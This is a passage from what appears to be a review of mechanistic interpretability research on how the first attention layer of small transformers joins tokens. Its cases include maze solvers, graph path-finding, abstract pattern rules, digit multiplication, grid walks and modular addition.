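Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, also found joined edges but no sign of climbing. They trained two-layer models to find shortest paths in undirected graphs with up to 10 nodes, a task that one-layer models failed to learn. A trained model reached 99.42% accuracy on unseen graphs.

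The input lists each edge as two nodes followed by a marker, which is the same token for every edge. In the second layer, one head attends to the markers of edges that contain the current node, and another to the markers of edges that contain the target. In a model with four heads, the first of these heads gave relevant markers an average weight of 0.75 and other markers 0.03, scaled so that the highest weight in each input is 1. Because all markers have the same embedding and the researchers shuffled the edges, the second layer could pick out the right markers only if the first layer had written the nodes' identities at the marker positions.

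The markers may hold more information than each edge's pair of nodes. Spectral methods assign coordinates to a graph's edges so that closely connected edges lie near one another. In the same model, distances between marker vectors after the first layer correlated at 0.92 with distances in these coordinates. Joining the two nodes in one vector would produce part of this correlation by itself, because edges that share a node would have partly identical vectors.

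From these findings, Cohen and colleagues derived a procedure that, at each step, takes the edge at the current node that is nearest to any edge at the target. The procedure solved 99.32% of the test set without the network. This is weak evidence that the model uses the procedure, because any two methods that are right 99% of the time agree on almost all problems. Cohen and colleagues also predicted that the model would need at least as many dimensions as a graph can have edges, which is 45 for 10 nodes. As predicted, a model with 32 dimensions failed and one with 64 succeeded, but other methods that store every edge separately might need as many dimensions.

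*Spectral Journey* and the tree study start from similar first layers but arrive at different algorithms. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes another algorithm, in which each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it and the layers merge paths, so the model's reach can grow exponentially with depth. Ma and Sojoudi prove that it is possible for a model with k layers, where k is at least 3, to look 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead. A six-layer model could therefore look nine edges ahead, compared with five if it climbed one level per layer. So we can infer very little about the later algorithm from joined edges in a first-layer map.

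### From a list of connections to a maze

Maze-solving models read a randomly ordered list of connections between neighbouring cells, followed by an origin and a target, and then write the path. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) showed that linear probes could reconstruct the walls of a whole maze from the vector at one position, the marker where the path begins. Their best model wrote exactly the correct path for 82.4% of held-out 6-by-6 mazes, and the maze was easiest to decode from an early layer of that model.

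Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found an "adjacency head" in a late layer, which attends from the current cell mostly to cells one open step away. This head seems to belong to a smaller model that was trained on mazes without forks and from which probes could not clearly decode the maze. The two findings therefore do not together show a single mechanism. The evidence was only correlational, and the researchers did not establish how the models turn a list of separate connections into a maze.

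*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, a follow-up from 2024, traces the first step of that process to the first layer. It examines two models nicknamed Stan and Terry, the best from a large sweep. Both have six layers, a width of 512 and about 19 million parameters. Stan uses learned position embeddings and eight heads per layer, and it solved 96.6% of its mazes. Terry uses rotary encoding and four heads per layer, and it solved 94.3%.

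A connection takes up four tokens:

`(0,1) ↔ (0,2) ;`

The two cells are one and three positions before the semicolon. The semicolons attend to one or both of these positions in three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's. A full attention map would show this as two broken diagonals, with an entry only in every fourth row. The paper therefore plots only the semicolon rows and shows how far back each one attends, which makes the switching between one and three positions easy to see.

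### A checkerboard of maze cells

The switching depends on whether a cell is even or odd, meaning whether its row and column numbers add up to an even or odd number. Even and odd cells alternate like the colours of a checkerboard. Of Stan's three heads, head 3 is biased toward even cells and head 7 toward odd ones. Head 5 more often splits its attention between the two places, and sometimes takes head 7's role.

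One step in a grid changes either the row or the column by one, so every connection joins an even cell to an odd one. The two specialised heads can therefore share the work without any conflict, whichever cell comes first:

| Connection as listed | Even-cell head attends | Odd-cell head attends |
|---|---|---|
| `(0,1) ↔ (0,2) ;` | one back | three back |
| `(0,2) ↔ (0,1) ;` | three back | one back |

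Both parts of this rule show up in the weights. In head 3's position–position table, every fourth row, where the semicolons are, has a band of high scores near the main diagonal. These scores direct the semicolon's attention to its own item. In the token–token table, the row for the semicolon as a query stands out most. Laid out on the maze grid, its scores form a checkerboard, and the scores of heads 5 and 7 favour the odd cells, which decides between the item's two cells. The evidence for both patterns comes from pictures of the tables, and according to the paper, the position scores are only the likely origin of the attention to the tokens one and three places back.

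The heads' OV circuits separate even cells from odd ones, as their attention patterns do. The researchers applied each head's W_OV to the embedding of every cell and measured the length of the resulting vector. Head 3 writes long vectors for even cells, while heads 5 and 7 write long vectors mainly for odd ones. So if head 3 puts some weight on an odd cell, that cell contributes little to the head's output.

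### From the attention heads to the path

The first layer could collect both cells at the semicolon without the model treating them as a connection. The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after the first layer, without giving it any explicit information about mazes. Replacing the residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction left the models' behaviour unchanged. To find the features that represent a connection, they trained small decision trees to predict, from the features at a semicolon, whether it closed a given connection.

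In Terry, each connection had a single feature that predicted it almost perfectly. Predicting a connection in Stan took two features, one specific to that connection and one that appeared for all connections. A second autoencoder trained on Stan gave the same result. The researchers suspect that Stan doesn't fully separate the maze from information about position.

They then compared these features with the heads' outputs. For each connection, they added up the outputs of Stan's three heads for its two cells, weighted by the average attention. The resulting vectors pointed in nearly the same directions as the autoencoder's features, but only after the researchers subtracted 0.6 times the general feature. They chose 0.6 to maximise the agreement. The agreement is still some evidence that the features match the heads' outputs, because a single factor shared by all connections can't create a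 separate match for each one.

This comparison skips the MLP, which comes between the heads and the autoencoder, but head patching includes it. The researchers replaced a head's output at the semicolon with its average over 500 examples without the connection, and measured how much the connection's features changed. In Stan the checkerboard appeared again, with each head affecting the connections that its attention and weights had suggested. The researchers scaled each head's effects so that the largest was 100%, so the results show which connections each head affects most, but not which head has the largest effect.

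Finally, they changed the features and let the model write a path. They added a connection by setting its feature at every semicolon to the highest value seen in a small sample, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. In one example, switching on Terry's feature for a connection between (1,2) and (1,3) made the model take a path through a wall that was still in the input. Across 200 examples per connection, such changes often altered the path as intended, though much less reliably in Stan, where adding a connection worked in 35% of cases.

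Together these experiments trace a connection from the model's weights to its behaviour, which few studies of first-layer maps do. The attention pattern suggested what to look for, but the interventions on features show that the model uses it.

### What did not fit

Stan's heads attend one and three places back up to about position 100, and five and seven places back after that. Each connection takes four tokens, so a semicolon past that point collects the cells of the previous connection instead of its own. In a list of 35 connections, this affects the last ten.

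The paper does not explain the change. The length of the training examples may be a clue. Some of them were fully connected 5-by-5 mazes, whose 24 connections fill 96 places, so the change comes close to where their lists end, though this may be a coincidence. The change need not hurt the model, because a later head that searches for a pair of cells can find it at any semicolon. But the last connection in the list would get no semicolon of its own, unless some other head or position collected it. The claim that each semicolon gathers the item it closes is therefore wrong for part of every long list, and an average over all semicolons could hide this.

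Adding connections also worked better than removing them. The paper suggests that the models rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Stan's failed removal tests aren't evidence for this, because they used mazes with one more connection than those in its training data, and Stan couldn't solve such mazes in the first place.

For Terry, adding a connection is a stronger intervention than removing one, because it writes the connection's feature at every semicolon, while removal changes only the semicolon where the feature was active. After a removal, the tokens of the two cells also stay in the input, so a later layer might join them again. A fairer comparison would add the feature at just one semicolon.

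Stan's difficulty with extra connections came from its position embeddings. Stan failed when given a longer list of connections, but it could still produce sensible paths when the same connections were added by switching on extra features. Its later layers can apparently handle more connections than the input format allows.

Terry fits the simple account least well. At every semicolon, at least one of its heads attends strongly to the two cells, but the heads don't divide the whole maze between even and odd. The lengths of their output vectors suggest such a division only within certain regions, and patching the heads had noticeable effects but showed no clear pattern. Yet Terry's features for connections were cleaner than Stan's.

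The researchers attribute the difference in features to the position encoding. But the two models also differ in their number of heads, and each is a single training run, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. Still, it shows that a model can join its items well without a clear checkerboard. A connection has no direction, so the order of its two cells doesn't matter. A head that attended equally to both cells would write a sum that still identifies the pair, as long as the cells' vectors are different enough. The model has 512 dimensions, which is easily enough for 49 such vectors.

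## How does the first layer find related tokens at varying distances?

In an edge list, the start of an edge is always one place before its end, but many related tokens are not a fixed distance apart. For example, the other mentions of node 7 in `7 →2 , 7 →9 , 3 →7 , 3 →5` can be anywhere in the list. A first-layer head can still find them through its token–token table.

### Same token or associated token

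A head that looks for copies of the current token needs a token–token table whose highest entry in each row is on the diagonal:

e_aᵀ W e_a > e_aᵀ W e_b for every other token b

If the embeddings have similar lengths and point in different directions, W could be a multiple of the identity matrix. A real head can only approximate this because it compares tokens along fewer directions than the residual stream has (64 versus 768 in GPT-2 Small), but the approximation is usually good enough to tell tokens apart.

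A head can also look for a partner of the current token. Linking `7` to `→7`, for example, takes high entries off the diagonal, because the two tokens have different embeddings. If all embeddings have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, one solution is

W = Σ e_a e_p(a)ᵀ

where the sum runs over all tokens a, and p(a) is the partner of a. Every token then scores 1 with its partner and 0 with everything else. The weight of 0.81 in the earlier four-token map was a match of this kind. A model can also blur the distinction by giving `7` and `→7` a common component and comparing only that, in which case the head finds both.

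In same-token matching, every token also matches itself, so it splits its attention between itself and any earlier copies. Suppose a match scores 4 and anything else scores 0. In `x y x`, the last token then puts 0.495 of its attention on the first token and 0.495 on itself. If the position–position table subtracts 4 from a position's score with itself, the weight on the first token rises to 0.96.

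Associated-token matching has a stricter limit because its table is fixed after training and can hold only pairings that are the same in every input. If the symbol B is defined as blue in one prompt and red in another, no first-layer table can hold both definitions.

### The third item in ABA and ABB

Li and Webb's abstract-pattern task requires matching tokens at varying distances. In the ABB example `tok13 tok49 tok49`, the earlier copy of the third token is one place back, while in the ABA example `tok49 tok13 tok49`, it is two places back.

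Li and Webb patched activations between the two prompts in pairs like this one, where the third token is the same. At the third token, patching affected the answer mainly through the first layer's attention output, and three heads there produced the effect. All three attend from the third token to the first in ABA and to the second in ABB. Patching at the end of the prompt also had an effect, but the two prompts have different tokens there, so this is little evidence about the rule.

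The paper describes these heads as attending to the earlier item with the same role, A or B, and calls them symbol abstraction heads, a name from earlier work on similar heads in large language models. But that item is also the same token as the current one, so a token–token table with a strong diagonal would produce this attention map without representing roles.

Li and Webb compared the heads' outputs across many prompts and found that the outputs were similar whenever the rule was the same, regardless of which tokens the prompts used. So the heads can't mainly be copying the token they attend to.

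The formula for a first-layer output suggests what they write instead. If a head puts all its attention on the copy, it adds W_OV(e + p₁) in the ABA example and W_OV(e + p₂) in the ABB example, where e is the same embedding both times. The difference is

W_OV(p₁ − p₂)

which depends only on position (ignoring layer normalisation) and is the same for every token. Li and Webb don't split the output this way, but it would explain the clusters. The head would find the copy by its content and then write down its place. "Role A" would mean "same as the item in place 1", and in this task the two descriptions can't come apart, because the first item is A by definition.

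Later layers apply the rule to the two new tokens. Li and Webb trained probes at the last position on prompts with one rule and tested them on prompts with the other. In the first five layers, the probes tracked which token was A and which was B. From the eighth layer on, they tracked which token was the correct answer. Accuracy was 100% in both sets of layers.

### How the result depends on the training data

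To find out when a model learns such a rule representation, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts built from the same tokens, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference at the third token of an ABA prompt, in every layer at once, should make the model follow ABB. The flip rate is the share of test prompts where the model then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires.

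| What varied | Least diverse data | Most diverse data |
|---|---|---|
| distinct training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| vocabulary size | 50: 0%; 100: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| number of rules (vocabulary of 100) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| share of tokens tied to one role | 100%: near 0% | 0%: 98% |

The models with few training prompts had failed to learn the task, since their accuracy on new prompts stayed low. With a vocabulary of 100, however, the models solved new prompts and still had a flip rate of 5%. The models whose tokens were all tied to one role also solved ordinary test prompts, with a flip rate close to zero.

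Repetition may explain the effect of vocabulary size. With 100 tokens there are only 19,800 possible three-token examples, so each occurs about 100 times in two million training prompts, and a model could learn the rule for each one separately. With 500 tokens, each example occurs about four times. The result for the number of rules may have a similar explanation. The ten rules use five-token examples, and the three rules that involve three different symbols allow about 2.9 million examples by themselves. The experiment therefore changed the length and variety of the examples along with the number of rules.

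The training curves in the appendix suggest that the role experiment also used a vocabulary of 100. If so, the 98% in the last row is hard to reconcile with the 5% for that vocabulary. The stage of training may explain the gap. Li and Webb generally measured the flip rate when accuracy first reached 95%, and with small vocabularies the rate rose sharply much later. Model size also matters. With a vocabulary of 50, a model with two layers and two heads per layer had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it solved the task, compared with 0% for the 12-layer model at the same stage.

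All these tests draw their tokens from the training vocabulary. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols? (2023)* had already used a stricter test, with an alphabet of 100 symbols that never occurred in training. A head could learn to match identical tokens from the training vocabulary by learning each diagonal entry of its table separately, but it can match identical unseen tokens reliably only if W acts on all embeddings in the same way.

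### Altered Transformers and a network without attention

Li and Webb then removed features of the Transformer that seem useful for symbolic computation, keeping a vocabulary of 10,000.

| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| standard Transformer | 100% |
| separate MLP weights for each position | 100% |
| one shared matrix for queries, keys and values | 100% |
| attention scores from a small MLP instead of a product | about 90%, with more variation |
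| plain multilayer perceptron, no attention | 100% in all five runs |

Some of these changes leave same-token matching intact. Separate MLP weights don't change the attention heads. Sharing one matrix between queries and keys may help, because a token's score with itself is then the squared length of its query, and no other token with a query of that length can score higher.

The most surprising result comes from the plain multilayer perceptron, which receives all the token embeddings concatenated into one vector and passes them through four blocks. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach maximum accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the Transformer. From these results, Li and Webb conclude that diverse data drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms and that architecture is not essential.

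The conclusion holds for the signature Li and Webb measured. A high flip rate shows that one vector, the same for all tokens, can switch the rule. It doesn't show that anything attends to a matching item, since the perceptron has no attention map. The intervention is also less specific in the perceptron, which has no separate stream for each position, so they had to add the vector to its whole hidden state. They don't determine how the perceptron implements the rule.

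A second task gave similar results. The prompt lists two pairs of an entity and an attribute and then repeats one entity, as in `Alice friendly Bob tall Bob`, and the answer is `tall`. Li and Webb swapped the pairs, which moves the matching entity without changing the answer. Patching between the two orders mattered mainly in the first layer, in two heads at the repeated entity. The outputs of the heads Li and Webb singled out clustered by whether the match was in the first or second pair. Heads in several later layers then retrieved the attribute. Flip rates were 100% for both the Transformer and the perceptron. They fell to 44% when all tokens were tied to one role, and to 23% with a vocabulary of five.

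Matching within one example is easier than matching between examples. In *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models*, Al-Saeedi and Härmä (2025) trained models on lists such as `33117737|66227767`, in which every group of eight digits follows the same template but uses different digits. Some heads attended from a place in a later group to the place just after the corresponding one in an earlier group. These heads appeared in the second or third layer, never the first, and models with one layer couldn't learn to predict the last digit. This is probably because a digit in the earlier group, such as a 3, is useless until the model has computed its role in that group. Al-Saeedi and Härmä identified these heads from attention maps alone, without interventions, so the heads' exact function is less certain.

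### Naming the person mentioned once

The sentence "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces this task to three names between a start marker and a query marker. The answer is `John` after `John Mary Mary` and `Mary` after `John Mary John`.

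A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it solved the task perfectly, with no MLP, no layer normalisation and only eight dimensions. The two heads read from the query marker as follows:

- One head attends almost equally to the first two names. Its output points most nearly in the direction of the sum of the two names' embeddings.
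- The other head puts about half its attention on the third name and most of the rest on the name that differs from it. Its output is closest to the correct name minus the incorrect one.

Adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name, because (correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct.

Adhikari ran several checks on this account. The eigenvalues of the first head's output table were all positive, which suggests copying, while those of the second head's were mixed. When all six names were given the same average embedding, the first head still divided its attention between the first two places, and the second still attended mainly to the third. A model trained without position embeddings reached only about 70% accuracy. According to the paper, the two heads' roles are not completely separate, because the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

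The second head can't be comparing the names directly, though its map may suggest otherwise because its target changes with the pattern. The query marker is the same in every input, so in a one-layer model its score for a name in a given position, such as Mary in second place, doesn't depend on the other names. The third name's position could attend to another copy of that name, but the result would stay at that position and never reach the query marker.

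Fixed preferences for certain names could produce the same average map. Suppose that the query marker scores one of the two names at 6 and the other at 0, and adds 3 for the third place. For inputs such as `John Mary Mary`, these invented scores give:

| Preferred name | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| the one mentioned once | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| the one mentioned twice | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
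| average | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

For any single input, the head attends almost entirely to the preferred name, although the average looks like a head that attends to both the third name and the name that differs from it. For `John Mary John`, the values for the first two places swap. With identical names, the third place would get a value of 0.91, which also fits the test with averaged embeddings. Attention maps for individual inputs would show whether the trained head works this way.

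In principle, the model could solve the task without matching names. One head could copy the first two names and another could subtract the third, each attending to fixed positions. There are also only 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all of them, so perfect accuracy doesn't rule out memorised exceptions.

In a two-layer version with one head per layer, attention from the third name changes with the pattern. Here the query does contain a name, so a real match is possible. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries eliminated nearly all the accuracy, and removing it from the values eliminated about 93%.

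### Symbols that find their copies in the question

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a task in which both kinds of match occur. A prompt defines a few symbols and functions and asks for a new combination, for example:

`A S B | A=red | B=blue | D=pink | B S D=pink blue pink`

The question comes first. The last item shows that S outputs its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the answer is `blue red blue`. The model has a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder, with eight heads per layer. It solved 94% of 2,000 new problems.

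In the encoder's first layer, one head attends from each symbol in the definitions to its copy in the question. The `A` in `A=red` attends to the `A` at the start of the question, and the `B` in `B=blue` to the `B` in third place. The head matches identical tokens, so the distance it spans depends on where the definition is. It writes the copy's position in the question to the symbol in the definition, which marks the `A` in `A=red` as "first argument".

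The link between `A` and `red` is an associated-token match that changes from prompt to prompt. The head that makes it is in the second layer, as the fixed table would suggest. Every `red` in the prompt attends to the symbol that means red and copies that symbol's position in the question. The first layer must already have joined `A` and `red` in some way, because the tokens alone don't show that they belong together. The decoder works out which argument comes next and attends to the colour with the matching position.

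Tang and colleagues traced this route backwards from the output, keeping one head at a time and mean-ablating the others. When they ablated both the first-layer head and another head that does the same job, the second-layer head's output no longer contained the information about the position in the question.

They also tested the content of the message directly by swapping the position embeddings of `A` and `B` in the first-layer head's values while leaving its attention map unchanged. The decoder's main output head then shifted its attention from red to blue, as predicted, and random shuffles of the position embeddings had no such systematic effect. This is strong evidence that the match depends on the position of the copy, which the attention map alone could not have shown.

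The swap reduced accuracy only from 94% to 76%. If this route were the only one, nearly every affected answer should have changed. Tang and colleagues attribute the smaller-than-expected drop to redundant heads, and removing any single head indeed had little effect.

A second model, with three layers each in the encoder and decoder, four heads per layer and functions of up to five arguments, had a similar circuit. The symbols can be at varying distances from their copies, but the model relies on a fixed layout within each item. Moving the function symbol from the second place to the first, from `A S B` to `S A B`, reduced performance to chance.

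### Digit pairs in multiplication

To multiply, a model must find digits at many different distances, and it must find them by their place rather than their value. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined a model with two layers and four heads per layer that multiplies two four-digit numbers, reading and writing the lowest digit first.

Let a₀ to a₃ and b₀ to b₃ be the digits of the two numbers and c₀ to c₇ those of the product, all numbered from the right. The total for k is the sum of all products a_i b_j with i + j = k, plus the carry from the previous digit. Its last digit is c_k, and the rest is the next carry. For 8331 × 5015, the total for k = 1 is 3·5 + 1·1 = 16, so c₁ is 6 and the carry is 1. For k = 2 it is 3·5 + 3·1 + 1·0 + 1 = 19, so c₂ is 9.

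The first layer gathers the digits for these products in advance, often at positions where the model has no answer digit to predict yet. For c₂, Bai and colleagues found the following pairs:

| Position | Digits that first-layer heads read there |
|---|---|
| b₀ | a₂ and b₀ |
| b₂ | a₁ and b₁ (one head), a₀ and b₂ (another head) |
| c₀ | a₁ and b₀ (one head), a₀ and b₁ (another head) |

Just before the model outputs c₂, two second-layer heads attend to these positions and a few others, and retrieve the information the first layer stored there. This information covers the three products for c₂ and two of the products that determine the carry.

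The distances vary from position to position. At b₀, the first layer reads from three places back and from b₀ itself. At b₂, one head reads from one and six places back, and the other reads from seven places back and from b₂ itself. But each position reads from the same places in every problem, so the position–position table can specify all the pairs, with one row for each position.

Bai and colleagues say that the first layer stores partial products. A head that divides its attention between two digits writes only a weighted sum of their vectors. This sum can identify the pair, just as a sum of two cells' vectors can identify a maze connection, but an MLP has to transform it to get the product.

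The evidence for this account comes from averaged attention maps, changes to single digits in the input, and probes. Changing a digit affected the answer digits it should affect, and a probe in the second layer could estimate the total for each digit. Bai and colleagues did not ablate heads or patch the stored vectors. Replacing the first-layer output at b₂ with the output from another problem would test whether the model retrieves the vector stored there.

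The model learned this through training that initially included written intermediate steps, which the researchers gradually removed, and it ended with 100% accuracy. An identical model trained only on problems and answers got less than 1% right. It never learned the middle digits c₃ to c₆, and neither did a model with 12 layers. Another two-layer model, trained to predict the running total as well as the answer, reached 99%. It had similar digit pairs in its first layer, but one of its second-layer heads attended to all the necessary digits at once.

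*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication (2026)* argues that the long distances come from writing the numbers in a single line. If the digit products are laid out in two dimensions, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This is compatible with the attention maps, but it means the distances in them come from the format rather than from multiplication.

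### Reversed answers

In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer model on an easier task, multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit. The model outputs the answer either in the usual order, as in `57257×2=114514`, or reversed, as in `57257×2=415411`.

The digit order changes the pattern in the attention map. In the usual order, the answer and the five-digit number both run from left to right, so the relevant digit is always eight places back. In the reversed order, the relevant digit moves left as the answer moves right, so it is three places back for the first answer digit, then five, then seven. The bright cells then lie on a diagonal that slopes the other way, where query and key positions add up to a constant (13 in this example). An attention score that depended only on distance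 could not produce this diagonal.

Even so, the reversed order is easier. With three heads, the model got 99.8% of answers right in reversed order and 89.8% in the usual order. Using six heads raised accuracy in the usual order only to 91.2%. Qiu and colleagues explain that a model writing the highest digit first has to anticipate carries from digits further right, but its three heads cover only three neighbouring digits.

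In the reversed order, the model can work out the carry from what it has already written. To write the third digit of `415411`, it needs 2·2 plus a carry. The digit before it came from 5·2 = 10, but the model wrote a 1, so a carry of 1 must have come in. That made the total 11, so 1 is carried again, and the third digit is 4 + 1 = 5. This works for any one-digit multiplier, because the carry is never more than 8.

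Qiu and colleagues used mean ablation on each head in turn and measured the loss on problems that require different operations:

| Head removed | Multiplying two digits | Carry | Using a carry and passing one on |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each operation depends mainly on a different head. This is much better evidence of specialisation than the maps, since general damage to the model would have affected all three columns alike. Qiu and colleagues call the smaller effects minor, which seems to understate them. If the loss is an average per digit, 1.258 means the model typically gives the correct digit a probability of only 28%. They also concentrated on the three-head model because its maps showed the clearest separation. In models with fewer heads, one head handled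 several operations, and in models with more, several heads handled the same operation.

The one-layer model's accuracy falls as more of the multiplier's five digits are allowed to be nonzero. It was 85.3% when only the last digit could be nonzero, 5.2% when the last two could, and 0% when all five could. It was 16.8% when only the first and last digits could be nonzero, which makes their partial products overlap less. The difficulty seems to come from adding overlapping products as well as from finding more digits.

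Reversing the answer did not help a single-layer model with five-digit multipliers, but a deeper model with reversed answers reached 99.9% accuracy without any written steps. This is hard to reconcile with Bai and colleagues' report that ordinary training failed, since their models also wrote the lowest digit first. The difference may come from the amount of data. Bai and colleagues used a fixed set of 80,800 problems, while Qiu and colleagues' deeper model saw about 320,000 randomly generated ones, if their training schedule also applied to it. Neither group tested this, so it is unclear whether a model needs special training to learn to store digit pairs or just more examples.

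## What is happening when first-layer attention is spread evenly?

A head that gives every available position the same weight averages the values at those positions, and several small models depend on that average. The useful information is then in the values, so the head is easy to dismiss as idle if one looks only at its attention pattern, which has no diagonals, blocks or grids.

### Averages, frequencies and counts

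If position t puts a weight of 1/t on each of the first t positions, the head writes

oₜ = W_OV · (1/t) Σ (eᵢ + pᵢ)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to t. Take the prefix `A B A A` and ignore the position embeddings. The average is ¾ e_A + ¼ e_B, so if the two embeddings point in different directions, a later layer can read off the frequencies 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying them by the length, 4, gives the counts 3 and 1.

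The prefix `A B A A A B A A` has the same average, although its counts are 6 and 2. The model needs the prefix length to tell the two apart. Under a causal mask, the position embedding at the query position can supply it, because the prefix that ends at position t has length t. The model has to multiply the average by the length after the attention, usually in the MLP.

Some questions, such as whether A is more common than B, can be answered from the frequencies alone, without multiplication. If a head writes +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the average is zero exactly when there are as many opening brackets as closing ones.

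Averaging also loses token order when there are no position embeddings, so `A A A B` gives the same result as `A B A A`. Long sequences are harder because one extra copy of a token changes its frequency by at most 1/t, where t is the sequence length.

A head whose query and key weights are zero also has a flat attention map, whether or not the rest of the model uses its output. A flat map alone therefore doesn't show that the model needs the average.

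### Finding a walker's position

The clearest example of useful averaging comes from *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*. Its models read a walk on a square grid, one move at a time (left, right, up or down), and predict the next move. In the simplest version, the walker starts at the origin and must be back there after 20 steps. The model reads up to eight of those steps. The best prediction depends only on where the walker is and how many steps it has taken.

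The first-layer head spreads its attention almost evenly over the moves so far. For move cᵢ at step i, it writes

w(cᵢ, i) ≈ b + a(cᵢ) + gᵢ

where b is a constant vector, a(cᵢ) depends only on the move and gᵢ only on the step number. As mentioned earlier, the interaction between the two is negligible. Averaging gives

oₜ ≈ b + (1/t) Σ a(cᵢ) + (1/t) Σ gᵢ

The vectors for left and right are roughly opposite, and so are those for up and down. Opposite moves therefore cancel, and the middle term depends only on the walker's coordinates xₜ and yₜ:

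(1/t) Σ a(cᵢ) ≈ (xₜ/t) · a(right) + (yₜ/t) · a(up)

The last term of oₜ depends only on the walk's length t, so it encodes that length. It varies mostly along one direction, roughly in proportion to log t.

For example, the moves right, right, up and left take the walker to (1, 1) in four steps. The attention output then contains the coordinates divided by time, (0.25, 0.25), and a code for t = 4. The correct probabilities for the next move depend on the coordinates divided by the number of steps remaining, so later layers have to multiply xₜ/t by t/(20 − t) to predict them. Here, the correct probabilities are 28.1% each for left and down, and 21.9% each for right and up.

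Across 36 trained Transformers, linear probes recovered xₜ/t, yₜ/t and log t from the residual stream after the first attention layer, explaining 84% to 99% of the variance on held-out positions and times. Conversely, in a selection of models, these three numbers explained 86% to 99% of the variance of the residual stream at that point, so it contains little else.

In the models with one layer and one head, information about earlier moves can reach the current position only through that head. These models reached the best possible loss, so they must be using the head's output. This is strong evidence for averaging even without an ablation, although it doesn't rule out some benefit from the slight unevenness in the attention map.

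The same coordinates appeared when the walk had two possible endpoints or had to avoid obstacles. The models for the different tasks were much less alike after the MLP. The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and have no attention. Most reached nearly the same loss, but none isolated the coordinates as clearly, which suggests that the clean coordinates come from the attention layer, not just the task.

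### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition gives the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 gives 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer model with four attention heads to add modulo 113, using inputs of the form `a b =`. The model gives its answer at the `=`, so attention has to bring information about both numbers there.

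The embeddings place each number a on several circles, at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. The trained model relies on five values of k. On each circle, adding numbers means adding angles, as in

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

This formula needs products, and a plain average of the two embeddings contains none.

The `=` puts less than half a percent of its attention on itself, so each head in effect divides its weight between a and b. The weight on a is close to

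A_a ≈ ½ + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb)

where α and β are constants for each head. Swapping the two numbers swaps the weights, so the average over all inputs is ½ for each number. An averaged attention map would therefore look flat, although the weight on a ranges from almost 0 to almost 1 on individual inputs.

If v(a) and v(b) are the vectors that a head writes for the two numbers, its output is

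½(v(a) + v(b)) + (A_a − ½)(v(a) − v(b))

The first part is what a flat head would write. The second multiplies two differences that both depend on the numbers. For example, if the attention follows the cosine and the head writes the sine, the product is

(cos wa − cos wb)(sin wa − sin wb) = ½ sin 2wa + ½ sin 2wb − sin w(a + b)

and its last term is one of the quantities the model needs.

Two of the four heads compute products in this way. The other two have opposite attention patterns but write almost the same vectors. Their weights on a add up to about 1, as do their weights on b, so together they write v(a) + v(b), which is twice what one flat head would write. Each head's pattern varies strongly with the input, but the variation cancels in the sum. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the pair makes up for small embeddings, which training encouraged by penalising large weights.

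The MLP and the output matrix do the rest of the computation. Most of the MLP's 512 neurons closely follow a formula made of the sines and cosines from a single circle and their products. The output matrix combines the neurons so that the logit of each candidate answer c is approximately a weighted sum of cos w(a + b − c) over the five circles. Each cosine peaks at the correct answer, but one circle would not separate it clearly from every wrong answer. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. On the circle with k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so the sum is higher for the correct answer.

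Nanda and colleagues tested this account by keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that correspond to the sines and cosines of the five circles. The loss fell by half. Removing those directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing. Setting the attention heads to zero also badly hurt performance, but this doesn't show that the model needs the products, because without attention the `=` position receives no information about a or b.

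### Addition with constant attention

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed every attention weight at 1. The query and key matrices therefore had no effect, and the heads could only add the two embeddings, not multiply them. The model still learned addition modulo 59 perfectly.

Halving the sum of two points on a circle gives their midpoint,

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

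where E_a and E_b are the embeddings of a and b on that circle. The midpoint always lies on a line through the centre, and a + b determines which line. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies towards 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies towards 9. Both are on the line from 3 to 9, and both pairs add up to 6 on the clock.

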